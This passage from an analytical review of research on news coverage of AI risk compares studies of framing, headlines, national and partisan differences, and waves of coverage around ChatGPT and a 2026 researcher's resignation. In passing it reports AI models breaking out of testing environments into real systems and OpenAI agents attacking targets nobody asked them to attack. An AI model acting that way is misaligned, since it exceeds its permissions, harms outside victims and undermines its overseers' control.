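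| **Neutral or unclear** | 74 | 80 | 37 | 36 |
| **AI in a positive role** | 56 | 58 | 35 | 29 |

One coder judged AI to be the source of danger in 35% of the sentences from before ChatGPT's launch and 64% of those from after it. The other coder's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Both found an increase far larger than the difference between their figures. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was reasonable but not high, with a kappa of 0.675 before the launch and 0.637 after it.

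The share of sentences that mention "AI risks" or the "dangers" of AI without explaining what might happen roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% for one coder and from 16% to 30.5% for the other. These unspecified threats contributed 30 of the 58 extra danger sentences for the first coder and 29 of the 73 for the second, while crime and cheating contributed 8 and 12. The table therefore gives only limited support to Ryazanov and colleagues' explanation of the overall shift, which puts more emphasis on fraud and other specific abuses.

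The row on extinction is the most relevant to catastrophic risk. One coder's count of sentences about extinction rose from 23 to 33, and the other's rose from 21 to 35. In samples of 200, the smaller increase could easily be chance and the larger is borderline. Other dangers grew faster, so extinction fell from about a third of the sentences in which the coders saw danger from AI to about a quarter.

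The absolute increase was still large. The program found 861 danger frames in the earlier period and 8,146 in the later one. If the samples are representative, sentences about extinction became roughly 15 times as common, with most of that again due to volume. The number of articles that mentioned AGI grew from 15 to 100, which was about 1.9% of the total in both periods. (Language that describes AI in human terms became slightly less common as a share of sentences.)

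### Two studies of headlines

Sanguinetti and Palomo compared almost the same two periods using only headlines. They collected 1,682 headlines from one national and one regional newspaper in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, Spain, France and Germany. The number rose about fivefold, from 273 before the launch to 1,409 after it. Positive headlines outnumbered negative ones in both periods, but the positive share fell by 26% and the negative share rose by 59%.

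The researchers wanted to measure "AI anxiety" instead of sorting headlines into positive and negative, which they thought were the wrong categories. AI anxiety is the feeling that AI is an alien force, independent of people and impossible to understand. They combined nine features of each headline into an index from 0 to 10, using a statistical method that reduces many related measures to a few. The features include AI as the grammatical subject, verbs normally used for people, references to the future, question marks, and a lack of named people and places.

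The index rose by 11% overall, with a 61% rise in the regional papers and a 7% fall in the national ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that regional newsrooms rushed to cover a subject they knew little about.

Part of the regional rise probably comes from a change in which papers supplied the headlines. The rise at four of the five regional papers was between 16% and 59%, less than for the group as a whole. La Voz de Galicia, which had the calmest headlines of the ten papers, published 79 AI headlines before the launch and only twice as many afterwards. The Manchester Evening News, which had the most anxious headlines, published 27 times as many as before. It therefore had much more weight in the later regional average, regardless of how each paper's own headlines changed.

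The index is also a loose measure of fear. A question such as "Will this app change how you shop?" would score on several features without mentioning any danger. The nine features were not very consistent with one another either. Their reliability score was 0.587, and researchers usually look for 0.7 or more.

Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, grouped 671 British headlines from January to May 2023 by theme. They put 248 (37%) under "Impending Danger". Another 26% explained what AI was or announced a product, 13% described useful abilities, and 11% described failures or misuse.

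"Impending Danger" covers very different dangers. Its examples include a Daily Mail headline about AI putting a quarter of jobs at risk and an Independent headline about Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation". The 37% therefore cannot be read as the share of headlines about catastrophe. It also does not show that coverage changed after ChatGPT's launch, because the sample starts a month later.

The monthly totals show that interest was still growing. They rose fivefold, from 38 headlines in January to 195 in May, although Roe and Perkins call the rise threefold in their conclusion. Most of the increase came in February, when there were 133 headlines, and the monthly total rose by less than 50% from then to May.

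### Why the studies disagree

Sanguinetti and Palomo found more positive headlines than negative ones in the spring of 2023, while Roe and Perkins found nearly three times as many headlines about danger as about useful abilities. Vicsek and colleagues mention similar disagreement about coverage after ChatGPT, citing a preprint by Karanouh that found it still mostly positive. Several differences in method could explain these conflicting results.

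A study's results depend partly on which outlets it includes. In the study by Vicsek and colleagues, the Wall Street Journal alone was enough to reverse the overall balance. Roe and Perkins used only British papers, including the tabloid Daily Star, and classed half of the Star's headlines as danger. Sanguinetti and Palomo included papers such as Le Monde and Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, which scored low on their index. Coverage also differs between countries and between left-wing and right-wing papers.

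The studies differ in how much an article has to be about AI to be counted. Ryazanov and colleagues accepted any article that mentioned AI in its text. Nguyen and Hekman required two mentions in the text or one in the title or summary, and Roe and Perkins required a keyword in the headline. A profile of a bank that mentions AI once in its text would enter the first sample but not the other two. Such articles are unlikely to discuss extinction, so including more of them lowers the share of articles that do.

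Sentiment software measures whether words sound pleasant or unpleasant, whereas a danger frame identifies a type of situation. An article about AI catching fraudsters, for example, contains a danger frame but is good news about AI. More than a quarter of the danger sentences from before ChatGPT put AI in a positive role like this. Sanguinetti and Palomo cite an El País headline about AI detecting breast cancer in the poorest women, and ask whether its emotion is positive or negative.

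Studies that code only headlines miss qualifications that appear in the full article, because headlines are short and editors write them to attract readers. Vicsek and colleagues coded whole articles and found that 49% discussed both costs and benefits to some degree, with one side dominant. A headline study has to classify most of those articles as being about either costs or benefits.

Following the same outlets with the same method for several years would remove some of these differences. CAIS does this in Germany. According to its *Media analysis*, the MeMo:KI project has examined the AI articles in the country's 34 widest-reaching news outlets every month since 2021. But the project sorts them mainly by topic, and knowing an article's topic is not enough to tell how it presents a danger.

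### How few studies isolate catastrophic risk

Most of these researchers studied AI news in general, so they grouped extinction and loss of control with other worries or left them out. The table shows each study's closest measure of catastrophic risk coverage.

| Study | Material | Closest measure to catastrophic risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Hekman | 3,098 articles, 2010–2021 | None | None |
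| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles, 2021–2022 | Threat to humanity's existence | "A few" articles |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 400 danger-related sentences, 2022–2023 | Extinction or danger to humanity | 10.5–11.5% before ChatGPT, 16.5–17.5% after |
| Sanguinetti and Palomo | 1,682 headlines, 2022–2023 | AI escaping human control, merged with three other fears | No separate category |
| Roe and Perkins | 671 headlines, 2023 | "Impending Danger", which includes job losses | 37% |
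| Graves-Sandriman | 240 British articles on generative AI, 2023 | Words about existential threat | 12.1% |
| Allaham and colleagues | 16,312 articles on AI's negative impacts, 2022–2024 | Existential risks | 7.24% |

The study in the last row runs furthest past the launch. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to find the articles that mentioned negative impacts of AI and to sort those impacts into categories. One category, existential risks, covered the end of the human race, loss of control leading to war or the use of nuclear weapons, and AI acting against human interests.

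Of the 16,312 articles that described negative impacts of AI, about half mentioned societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation, and a third mentioned legal and rights-related risks such as privacy and discrimination. About 1,180 (7.24%) mentioned existential risks, which is roughly 3% of all the AI articles collected. The share mentioning existential risks varies between countries, as do the shares for most risk categories in the later study by Allaham and colleagues. These figures combine nearly three years of articles, so they cannot show whether attention to existential risk rose or fell after 2023.

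They are also approximate. The team checked GPT-4o against 1,060 impacts that people had sorted by hand, and kept only the categories in which it identified at least 70% of the impacts people had assigned to them. In a few of those, only 60-odd per cent of the impacts GPT-4o assigned to the category matched the human sorting. The existential category also leaves out AI advice on building chemical or biological weapons, a major form of catastrophic misuse, which the researchers put under content safety with child abuse material and sexual harassment.

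Nerlich's search for "existential risk" returned roughly 200 results from British papers over 16 years, or about one a month on average. Roe and Perkins found 195 headlines about AI in May 2023 alone. Even allowing for the different search methods, the phrase had been rare for most of those 16 years.

Nerlich saw a clear increase in the use of "existential risk" across all English-language news from around 2017, well before ChatGPT. That year, the British papers quoted Musk calling AI a fundamental existential risk for civilisation. The phrase is a poor measure of the peak in 2023, however, because the Center for AI Safety's statement refers to the "risk of extinction" instead.

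## Differences between countries and between left and right

Most counts of AI news cover American or British outlets, or combine many countries into one figure. A handful of studies compare countries, or outlets with different political leanings, and find that the harms they cover differ clearly. Few of these studies count catastrophic risk separately either, so there is little evidence about which countries or outlets cover it most.

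### Six countries compared

The most detailed comparison is the six-country study by Allaham and colleagues, which covers January 2022 to October 2024. The table shows the share of each country's articles on AI's negative impacts that mentioned each of four of the study's seven risk classes. One article could mention several classes.

| Country | Articles | Socioeconomic and environmental | Misuse | Discrimination and toxicity | System safety |
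|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,983 | 37.4% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 20.1% |
| United Kingdom | 2,114 | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.9% |
| India | 1,255 | 28.9% | 34.6% | 15.5% | 14.8% |
| Australia | 561 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 20.5% | 14.4% |
| Israel | 266 | 25.2% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 21.4% |
| South Africa | 206 | 44.7% | 32.5% | 24.3% | 18.4% |

Socioeconomic risk, which includes job losses, inequality and environmental damage, was the most common class in South Africa and the United States. Misuse was the most common in the other four countries. For all seven classes except privacy and security, the differences between countries were larger than chance would easily explain.

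Israel's 21.4% for system safety, however, comes from only 57 articles and has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so its small lead over the United States could easily be chance. The gap of about five points between the United States and India is more reliable, because both samples are much larger.

The table also partly compares individual newsrooms, because a few outlets dominate some of the national samples. The Jerusalem Post supplied 71% of the Israeli articles, and the Daily Maverick supplied 72% of the South African ones. About three-quarters of the Indian articles came from The Times of India and NDTV. In the United States the three largest contributors were Forbes, Fortune and Business Insider, which are likely to write a lot about jobs and markets.

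The sample includes only articles in English, so it leaves out the Hindi, Hebrew and Afrikaans press. It does cover some papers with paywalls, with 366 articles from The New York Times and 191 from The Times of London.

### Why "system safety" does not measure catastrophe

The seven classes come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. Its system safety class has five parts:

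- AI pursuing goals that conflict with human goals
- AI with dangerous capabilities that could cause mass harm
- AI that performs unreliably
- AI whose decisions people cannot explain
- The welfare and rights of AI systems

Only the first two deal directly with catastrophe. If a country's press doubled its coverage of extinction and cut its coverage of faulty chatbots by the same number of articles, the total would not change.

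The class also omits some catastrophic risks. Weapons development falls under misuse, and competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems falls under socioeconomic risk. GPT-4o agreed perfectly with the human coders on this class, so its sorting didn't cause the omission. To capture these risks, the researchers would have needed to report the smaller categories separately.

### Left and right in the United States

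Allaham and colleagues also compared American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check that sort them into five groups from left to right. Right-biased outlets mentioned socioeconomic risk in 25.7% of their articles on AI's negative impacts, compared with 36.7% for left-biased outlets and 40.2% for right-centre ones. Right-biased outlets mentioned misuse most often, in 43.1% of these articles, followed by left-biased outlets at 36.2%.

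Right-biased outlets worried about the government using AI to suppress conservative views, while left-biased outlets worried about AI promoting extremist content and false claims of voter fraud.

In the system safety class, right-biased outlets focused on extinction and loss of control. One example from the study describes AI annihilating humankind in an "existential catastrophe". Left-biased outlets wrote more about unreliable products, for example describing ChatGPT as having no moral compass and guardrails that are easy to break.

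This contrast is suggestive, but the researchers support it with quoted examples rather than counts of how many articles of each kind the two groups published. A few left-biased articles discussed AI giving terrorists advice on biological weapons, but those fell under misuse.

The choice of outlets may explain part of the contrast. Mashable, which covers consumer technology, supplied more than a third of the left-biased articles, so a focus on faulty products is unsurprising. Only about 6% of the American articles came from right-biased outlets, mostly Hot Air, NewsBusters and The Daily Caller, which publish a lot of political commentary. A comparison of Fox News with MSNBC, or of two general newspapers, might give a different result.

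### A separate count of existential risk

The same team's 27-country study does have a separate class for existential risk, which Allaham and colleagues found in 9.1% of right-biased outlets' articles on negative impacts and 6.8% of left-biased outlets'. This difference points in the same direction as the American examples but does not independently confirm them, because both studies used the same news database, period and political ratings.

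GPT-4o also made coding errors. In a test against human coders, it found 95% of the 38 impacts they had called existential, but a quarter of the impacts it labeled existential belonged in other categories. The prompt in the paper defines existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently because the wording was copied from the ethics entry. GPT-4o seems to have relied on the category's name instead. If its errors were more common for one group of outlets, they could account for some of the two-point gap.

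Right-biased outlets in Oceania mentioned existential risk in 23.1% of their articles, the highest share of any group. That percentage and the 61.5% for societal risk would both fit a sample of just 13 articles.

A partisan difference can appear to reverse when studies define risk categories differently. In the 27-country study, right-biased outlets in North America mentioned "societal risks" more than any other group, at 58.8%. In the six-country study, right-biased American outlets mentioned "socioeconomic" risks least. Only the first category includes political manipulation and deception.

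Research elsewhere has found no consistent partisan pattern. According to Allaham and colleagues, a 2018 study by Brennen and colleagues found that right-leaning British outlets stressed economics and national security, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination and privacy. Roe and Perkins found no strong polarisation in British headlines from 2023. In the Netherlands, Vergeer found that business newspapers were more favourable to AI than national newspapers, and Vicsek and colleagues found something similar for the Wall Street Journal in their American study. A paper's readership may therefore matter as well as its politics.

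### Richer and poorer countries

Several studies compare news coverage in the Global North, roughly the richer industrialised countries, with coverage in the Global South. One of the broadest, by Ittefaq and colleagues (2025), covers 12 countries. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* (Bucchi, Neira-Mellado and colleagues, 2026) draws on that study and other research to describe the general pattern. Outlets in both regions write mostly about technological trends, business and economic effects. Since ChatGPT's release, regulation, privacy and algorithmic bias have received more attention in the North but have generally remained marginal in the South. None of these subjects is catastrophic risk, so the pattern does not show which region's press discusses extinction more.

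Bárbara Mota studied 6,829 articles about AI and politics published between 2010 and 2024 in twelve major newspapers, six from the North and six from the South. According to Freie Universität Berlin (2026), Mota found two moments when AI became more political. The first was the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, which drew attention to the use of algorithms in elections. The second was the release of ChatGPT, after which coverage of AI and politics grew more than sixfold in two years. Mota attributes the contrasting narratives in the North and South to the two regions being at different stages of adopting AI.

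In the 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues found the most attention to existential risk in Europe and the Middle East, where about 9% of articles on negative impacts mentioned it, compared with 6.7% in North America. African outlets mentioned it least. But the regional labels are misleading, because British and Irish outlets supplied 87% of the European articles collected, and Israeli outlets supplied 92% of those from the Middle East. The study included no outlets from Arab countries or Latin America.

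Other evidence on these regions is sparse and mostly concerns tone or subject:

- **Africa:** Nkoala, Matsilele and colleagues (2025), in *AI hype through an African lens*, found that online news stories about AI appeared mainly in technology sections (36%) and business sections (19%). The stories emphasised tools and solutions over wider effects on society.
- **The Arab world:** The media-monitoring company Carma analysed 12,000 articles from 2025, published in 37 markets. As Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* reports, 57% were positive. European coverage was cautious, while outlets in the Middle East and North Africa presented AI as an opportunity for development.
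- **China:** Research that Bucchi and colleagues review found that Chinese media stressed generative AI's role in educational innovation, whereas media in the North stressed risks to academic integrity.
- **India:** One comparison of generative-AI news, which Bruinsma and colleagues summarise, found that Indian outlets focused on companies developing the technology. British and Australian outlets gave more attention to regulation and security.
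- **Pakistan:** *Representations of AI in Pakistani Newspapers* covers columns in three English-language dailies from January 2023 to January 2024. Their tone ranged from optimistic to cautious, and the most common frames were AI's risks and rewards, its role in education and its role in the legal system.

Of these comparisons, only Carma's study covers 2025, and none covers September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation made extinction a major news story. The American partisan data end in October 2024, just before the presidential election, so they don't include any later change in how the two sides cover AI.

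### Sweden, Chile and Taiwan

Single-country studies can use the local language and examine outlets more closely. Of the 74 Swedish opinion pieces that Bruinsma and colleagues coded, 32 did not make risk a core argument, 31 dealt with short-term risk and 11 with long-term risk, the category that includes existential threats. The short-term category also grew faster after ChatGPT's release.

Academics wrote eight of the 11 pieces on long-term risk, academics and industry authors together wrote two, and one came from industry. No politician, non-governmental organisation or computer scientist made long-term risk a core argument. One mathematician wrote four of the 11, so one person's decision to write for newspapers noticeably changed the national total. The result applies only to opinion pages, since the team did not study news reports.

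For Chile, Bucchi and colleagues analysed 1,466 articles from six news sites, all with AI in the headline. They split the articles at 1 January 2023. Software grouped words that often appeared together into topics, and a second program counted words associated with eight emotions. The three largest topics in each period were:

| Rank | Before 2023 | From 2023 to October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI and human identity | Generative AI and uncertain knowledge |
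| 2 | Laws to manage AI's risks | Faster medical advances |
| 3 | AI replacing workers | Progress without mention of risks |

The team describes this as a shift from concern to optimism. Fear had been prominent in the earlier topics on laws and jobs but became less so. The last topic in the later period had the highest trust of any topic in either period.

The results fit that description only partly. After ChatGPT's release, the largest topic was uncertain knowledge, which contained more sadness and anger than the other two. It included computer predictions of devastating earthquakes and bans on ChatGPT. This topic and the medical one accounted for 77% of the later articles, so the topic with no mention of risks made up at most 23%. Counting emotional words is also a crude way to measure attitudes to AI. The medical topic, for example, contained a fair amount of anger and disgust, probably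 because the articles mentioned degenerative diseases.

Valderrama and colleagues, who studied four Chilean newspapers from 2008 to 2023 with a broader search, found no significant change in topics. Industry hype was present throughout, and criticism grew somewhat. Bucchi and colleagues attribute the difference in results to their own larger set of outlets and narrower focus on headlines. They also describe the earlier coverage as attentive to "existential risks", but their examples are job losses, regulation and human creativity, so their study does not show that Chilean outlets once covered the risk of extinction and then stopped.

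Taiwanese news is optimistic about AI because it often presents the technology as a national success. In the master's thesis *When ChatGPT Took Center Stage*, Kung (2026) analysed 988 articles about generative AI from four outlets and found that they often connected AI with Taiwan's semiconductor industry and its place in the global supply chain.

### Do the explanations hold up?

Researchers often attribute national differences in coverage to industrial policy. In their account, a government that wants to build an AI industry promotes the technology, and journalists adopt its view. Taiwan and Canada fit this account. Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge argue that the Canadian press avoided controversy about AI while officials promoted the industry as a national project.

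None of these studies measured the effect of such policies on coverage. Kung found that articles connect AI with national industry, but this does not show that the industry or the government caused the optimism. The Chilean study compared only two periods, so it cannot separate the policy's effect from ChatGPT's. The United States also fits poorly with a simple version of the theory, because it has the largest AI industry of the six countries in the first table, yet its outlets mentioned system safety more often than those of most of the others.

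The effect of media ownership has been studied even less. Bucchi and colleagues included outlets with different owners and political views but analysed them as a single source, and they list the effect of ownership as an open question. Allaham and colleagues measured political leaning, but two outlets with the same leaning can have very different owners. A better test would compare outlets before and after a change of owner.

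Reliance on foreign news copy should make coverage in different countries more alike. There is some sign of this in Chile, where The New York Times and The Washington Post became prominent names in later articles because local sites had reproduced some of their reporting. *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* notes that syndicated stories circulate between English- and Spanish-language outlets, though often with a different emphasis. Coverage may also be similar because newspapers are responding to the same events and companies. This could explain why the newspapers in the University of Manchester study, from the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, all treated AI's impact as inevitable.

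None of these researchers reports what share of a country's AI coverage comes from abroad. Common methods can hide that share. Ryazanov and colleagues, for example, deleted thousands of duplicate articles before their analysis. If researchers labelled the copies and traced them to their source, they could measure how much of what newspapers in Santiago or Nairobi publish about extinction came from American newsrooms.

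## What sets off waves of coverage

Waves of AI coverage often start with a company's announcement or an insider's warning, but their size depends largely on what others do next. ChatGPT attracted some attention when OpenAI released it, but the large increase in coverage came about two months later, when other companies made announcements. In September 2026, a researcher's resignation became a much bigger story after colleagues, politicians and chief executives responded to it.

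### How a launch becomes a wave

AI labs often brief journalists before a launch under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. Some journalists also get early access to the product. Several outlets can then publish detailed articles within minutes of the announcement. Their reporters have had to rely mostly on the company's account, and outside experts may not have had a chance to test the model.

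Stories about danger also come from the documents that labs publish with their models. These documents, often called model cards or system cards, describe tests for risks such as deception or help with weapons. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, notes that Anthropic's run to hundreds of pages. She quotes Amodei, the company's chief executive, conceding that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Reporters on deadline can't repeat the tests, so they usually take the company's word for an alarming result.

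The best evidence on what happens next comes from CJR's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, a study by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. It used Media Cloud, a database of online news, and data on television from the GDELT Project. ChatGPT had more than a million users within days of its release on 30 November 2022, but online coverage did not really pick up until January and February 2023. Around that time:

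- BuzzFeed announced that it would use ChatGPT to create content.
- Microsoft built a ChatGPT-powered chatbot into its search engine, Bing.
- Google announced a competitor, Bard.

Television stations began running stories about chatbots almost daily at roughly the same time. Roe and Perkins's count of British headlines also fits this timing, since it grew most in February.

The charts show when coverage grew but not what caused the growth. People were also starting to use ChatGPT at school and at work, which would have produced stories even without Google. Still, the announcements turned a story about one company's product into one about competition between large companies, which business reporters could follow from day to day. CNBC had the most coverage of any television channel in the study, and business channels had more than general cable news channels.

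Six months after its release, ChatGPT was getting about as much coverage as cryptocurrencies did in 2021, when the price of Bitcoin peaked. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society suggested to CJR that one reason was the technology's direct implications for journalism. Paris Martineau, a technology reporter, said that falling advertising revenue, smaller newsrooms and the need for search traffic encourage editors to cover every angle of a popular subject.

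Commentary follows the news. Felix Simon, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, described a cycle that starts with promises about a new technology. Coverage then splits between predictions of utopia and of apocalypse, though the apocalypse may be for an industry or for democracy rather than for humanity. After a few months, journalists turn to the technology's actual effects and interest cools. The Tow Center saw little sign of cooling by the spring of 2023.

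### Testing the effect of a release

In *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Paluch (2026) tested whether journalists wrote differently after the release of three OpenAI models. Software scored the tone of 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets, all containing the phrase "artificial intelligence". More positive language received higher scores. Paluch then compared the scores from the 30 days before and after each release.

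In simplified form, the statistical model is:

tone = a + (b × day) + (c × after) + (k × day × after)

"Day" is the number of days from the release, and "after" is 0 before the release and 1 after it. The daily trend in tone is therefore b before the release and b + k after it. Paluch tested k, the change in the trend, measured in standard deviations (SD) per day.

| Release | Change in daily trend (k) | Adjusted p-value |
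|---|---|---|
| GPT-1, June 2018 | −0.020 | 0.307 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | −0.044 | 0.024 |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | −0.015 | 0.307 |

Only the change after GPT-3 was statistically significant, and GPT-3 may not have caused it. Paluch notes that the model was known mainly to specialists at first. The month after its release, amid protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped or suspended sales of facial recognition to American police, which gave journalists a grim AI story unrelated to OpenAI. A second measure, which compared hopeful and fearful language about the future, did not change significantly after any of the three releases.

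The overall result for ChatGPT hides differences between outlets. The trend in tone became more positive in left-leaning and centrist outlets and more negative in right-leaning ones. But some of the results for these smaller groups are hard to believe. In centrist outlets, the trend changed by −0.258 SD a day after GPT-1's release. This would require tone to have moved by at least 7.7 SD over the 60 days, even though Paluch had excluded articles more than 3 SD from the average. The most likely explanation is that there were very few centrist articles in that window.

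The thesis is weak evidence that ChatGPT's release left the tone of coverage unchanged. Its data end on 30 December 2022, before the growth that the Tow Center found. The search also missed articles that mentioned ChatGPT without using the phrase "artificial intelligence". And k measures a change in trend, so a sudden drop in tone that then held steady would appear in c instead.

Paluch did not test the number of articles, which can rise sharply without any change in average tone. Suppose newspapers publish ten neutral articles about AI in a month, each with a tone score of 0. After a launch they publish 60, half enthusiastic (+1) and half alarmed (−1). The average is still 0, but 30 articles are now alarmed, up from none. Simon's split between apocalypse and utopia would have this effect. Between 2018 and 2024, tone in Paluch's sample fell by only 0.031 standard deviations a year, or about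 a fifth of one over the whole period.

### The wave of September 2026

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Pacific time, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

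The Wall Street Journal published the story that night. In *Anthropic Researcher Quits Over ‘Out-of-Control’ AI Fears*, Ramkumar (2026) quotes Coxon as expecting that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Someone had copied the opening of the article to a web forum by 8:51 p.m. Pacific time, so Coxon had probably spoken to the newspaper before he posted. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the technology blogger paddo (2026) says unnamed sceptics claim that the article appeared 18 minutes before the posts. Paddo considers this an ordinary press embargo, which anyone leaving with a message would arrange.

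Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied within hours that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account.

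The story then spread from technology and business reporters to general news, politics and commentary:

- **9 September, early morning:** Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, an article for The Next Web, gives Hubinger's reply as much weight as the resignation.
- **9 September, afternoon:** The news agency Associated Press sends out a story that general newspapers such as Newsday publish. NPR broadcasts Huo's *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns* (2026) on its programme *All Things Considered*.
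- **9 September, evening:** Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an interview for Axios, reports that Coxon left two months before he would have received his Anthropic shares.
- **10 September:** Fortune asks why the post spread so widely, so the attention is now a story in itself.
- **13 September:** Coxon appears on a Sunday political programme, as ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) reports. Amodei responds to him on CNN.
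- **14 September:** Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, tells Fortune's readers that the message is old, but people are now scared enough to believe it.
- **17 September:** An Indian newspaper's profile, Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), links to its report that two Google DeepMind researchers have also quit with a warning.

Some details changed as the story spread. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) that the posts "reached more than 100 million people overnight", but that figure counts views, and one person can view a post several times. ABC News called Coxon a former safety researcher at both companies, but according to the Free Press Journal, he had switched from training models to safety research only a week before he resigned.

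Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on Saturday 12 September, prompted a second round of coverage. As Ball summarises it, Amodei still thought the 2023 letter calling for a pause had been premature, but he had changed his mind about slowing down because AI systems had begun to help build their successors and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman agreeing the same day and promising to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Elon Musk also reacted favourably. As with ChatGPT, rivals' responses gave journalists something new to report.

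Amodei said on CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. That made an easy headline, but paddo points out that they agreed about the problem, not the remedy. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities might be necessary, whereas Amodei's essay said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Politicians had joined in by 9 September, when Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Lichtenberg reports that within about 48 hours the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. The resignation did not start all of this. Sanders was already drafting his bill, according to paddo, and the UN's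 human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for guarantees on AI safety the same week.

### Why this warning and not earlier ones

Lichtenberg counts at least four similar resignations or group statements by AI insiders since 2023. In February 2026, for example, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril". In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development.

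Paddo thinks Coxon's warning spread because current staff confirmed it. A warning from someone who resigns is one person's claim, but it becomes a disclosure about the company when the head of alignment research agrees and gives a probability. Garfinkle's explanation, that the public was more willing to believe such a warning, is also plausible, since OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by their models that summer. Comparing Coxon with Sharma cannot separate the two explanations, because both the staff's support and the break-ins came after Sharma had left.

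It is also hard to say how long the wave lasted. News reports and interviews continued for at least nine days, and opinion writers were still discussing extinction in October. On 8 October, Jones complained in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026) that few journalists had scrutinised Coxon's claims. On 16 October, Fortune published Messer's *The death of humanity* (2026), a column arguing that extinction is not coming. These dates do not show when coverage peaked or how quickly it fell.

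To measure the size of a wave of coverage, researchers would need a daily count of articles from a fixed set of outlets, like the one the Tow Center made for ChatGPT. Reporters instead cited the number of views on Coxon's first post, which had reached 169 million by 13 September. That number measures the post's audience rather than the amount of press coverage. Comparing posts on X would also miss much of the wave that followed Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in 2023, because he gave his warning in an interview with The New York Times.

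### When the danger is part of the announcement

Companies sometimes announce a danger themselves. The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI published only a small version, citing concerns that people would use the full one for fake news, spam and other abuse. It let some journalists try the model in advance, and news outlets ran headlines that the model might be "too dangerous to release". OpenAI then published larger versions in stages. When it released the full model that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

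In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of testing environments and into real computer systems. Both companies paused some of their evaluations. The Associated Press recalled in September that the announcements had "caused a stir".

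These announcements gave journalists different things to check. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was a forecast of how people would behave, which nobody could verify at the time. Anthropic's claim about Mythos was about an ability the model already had, so software makers could confirm the flaws the model found, even though most reporters could not try it. The break-ins had already happened and had outside victims. A reporter who treats all three as a company saying its product is dangerous misses these differences in evidence.

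### Marketing or sincere warning?

Critics often read such warnings as marketing. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who say their products could wipe out humanity are also saying that their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) notes that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion and was winning the race that Amodei proposed to slow.

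Coxon anticipated this reading and wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". He told Mills that he no longer stood to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, because he had left before any of his shares vested. This supports his sincerity, but he still had a financial interest in AI through his equity in OpenAI. He also did not accuse Anthropic of wrongdoing that others could investigate. He said that he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would do in future.

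Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings of extinction can double as a sales pitch. This could be true even if everyone giving them is frightened, because the effect of a warning can differ from the speaker's motive. A rise in investment after a warning would therefore not show that the warning was insincere.

Evidence about motive would have to come from what people say and do when they have nothing to sell. Coxon claimed that AI executives express fear in private and soften their language for the press. If he is right, their public warnings understate what they believe, whereas the marketing explanation implies that they exaggerate it.

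## Who gets quoted

No AI catastrophe has happened, so news about the risk consists largely of what people say about it. In the available counts, industry sources outnumber academics, and journalists repeatedly quote a few well-known people. Quoting outside experts is also difficult because their estimates of the risk differ widely.

### Counting the sources

In their 2018 study of British AI news, Brennen and colleagues found that 33% of sources came from industry and 17% were academics. The follow-up, the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, examined which academics get into the news. The team listed the 150 AI scholars in Britain and the 150 in the United States with the most academic citations, then counted how often 114 major news outlets had mentioned each one between 1980 and September 2019.

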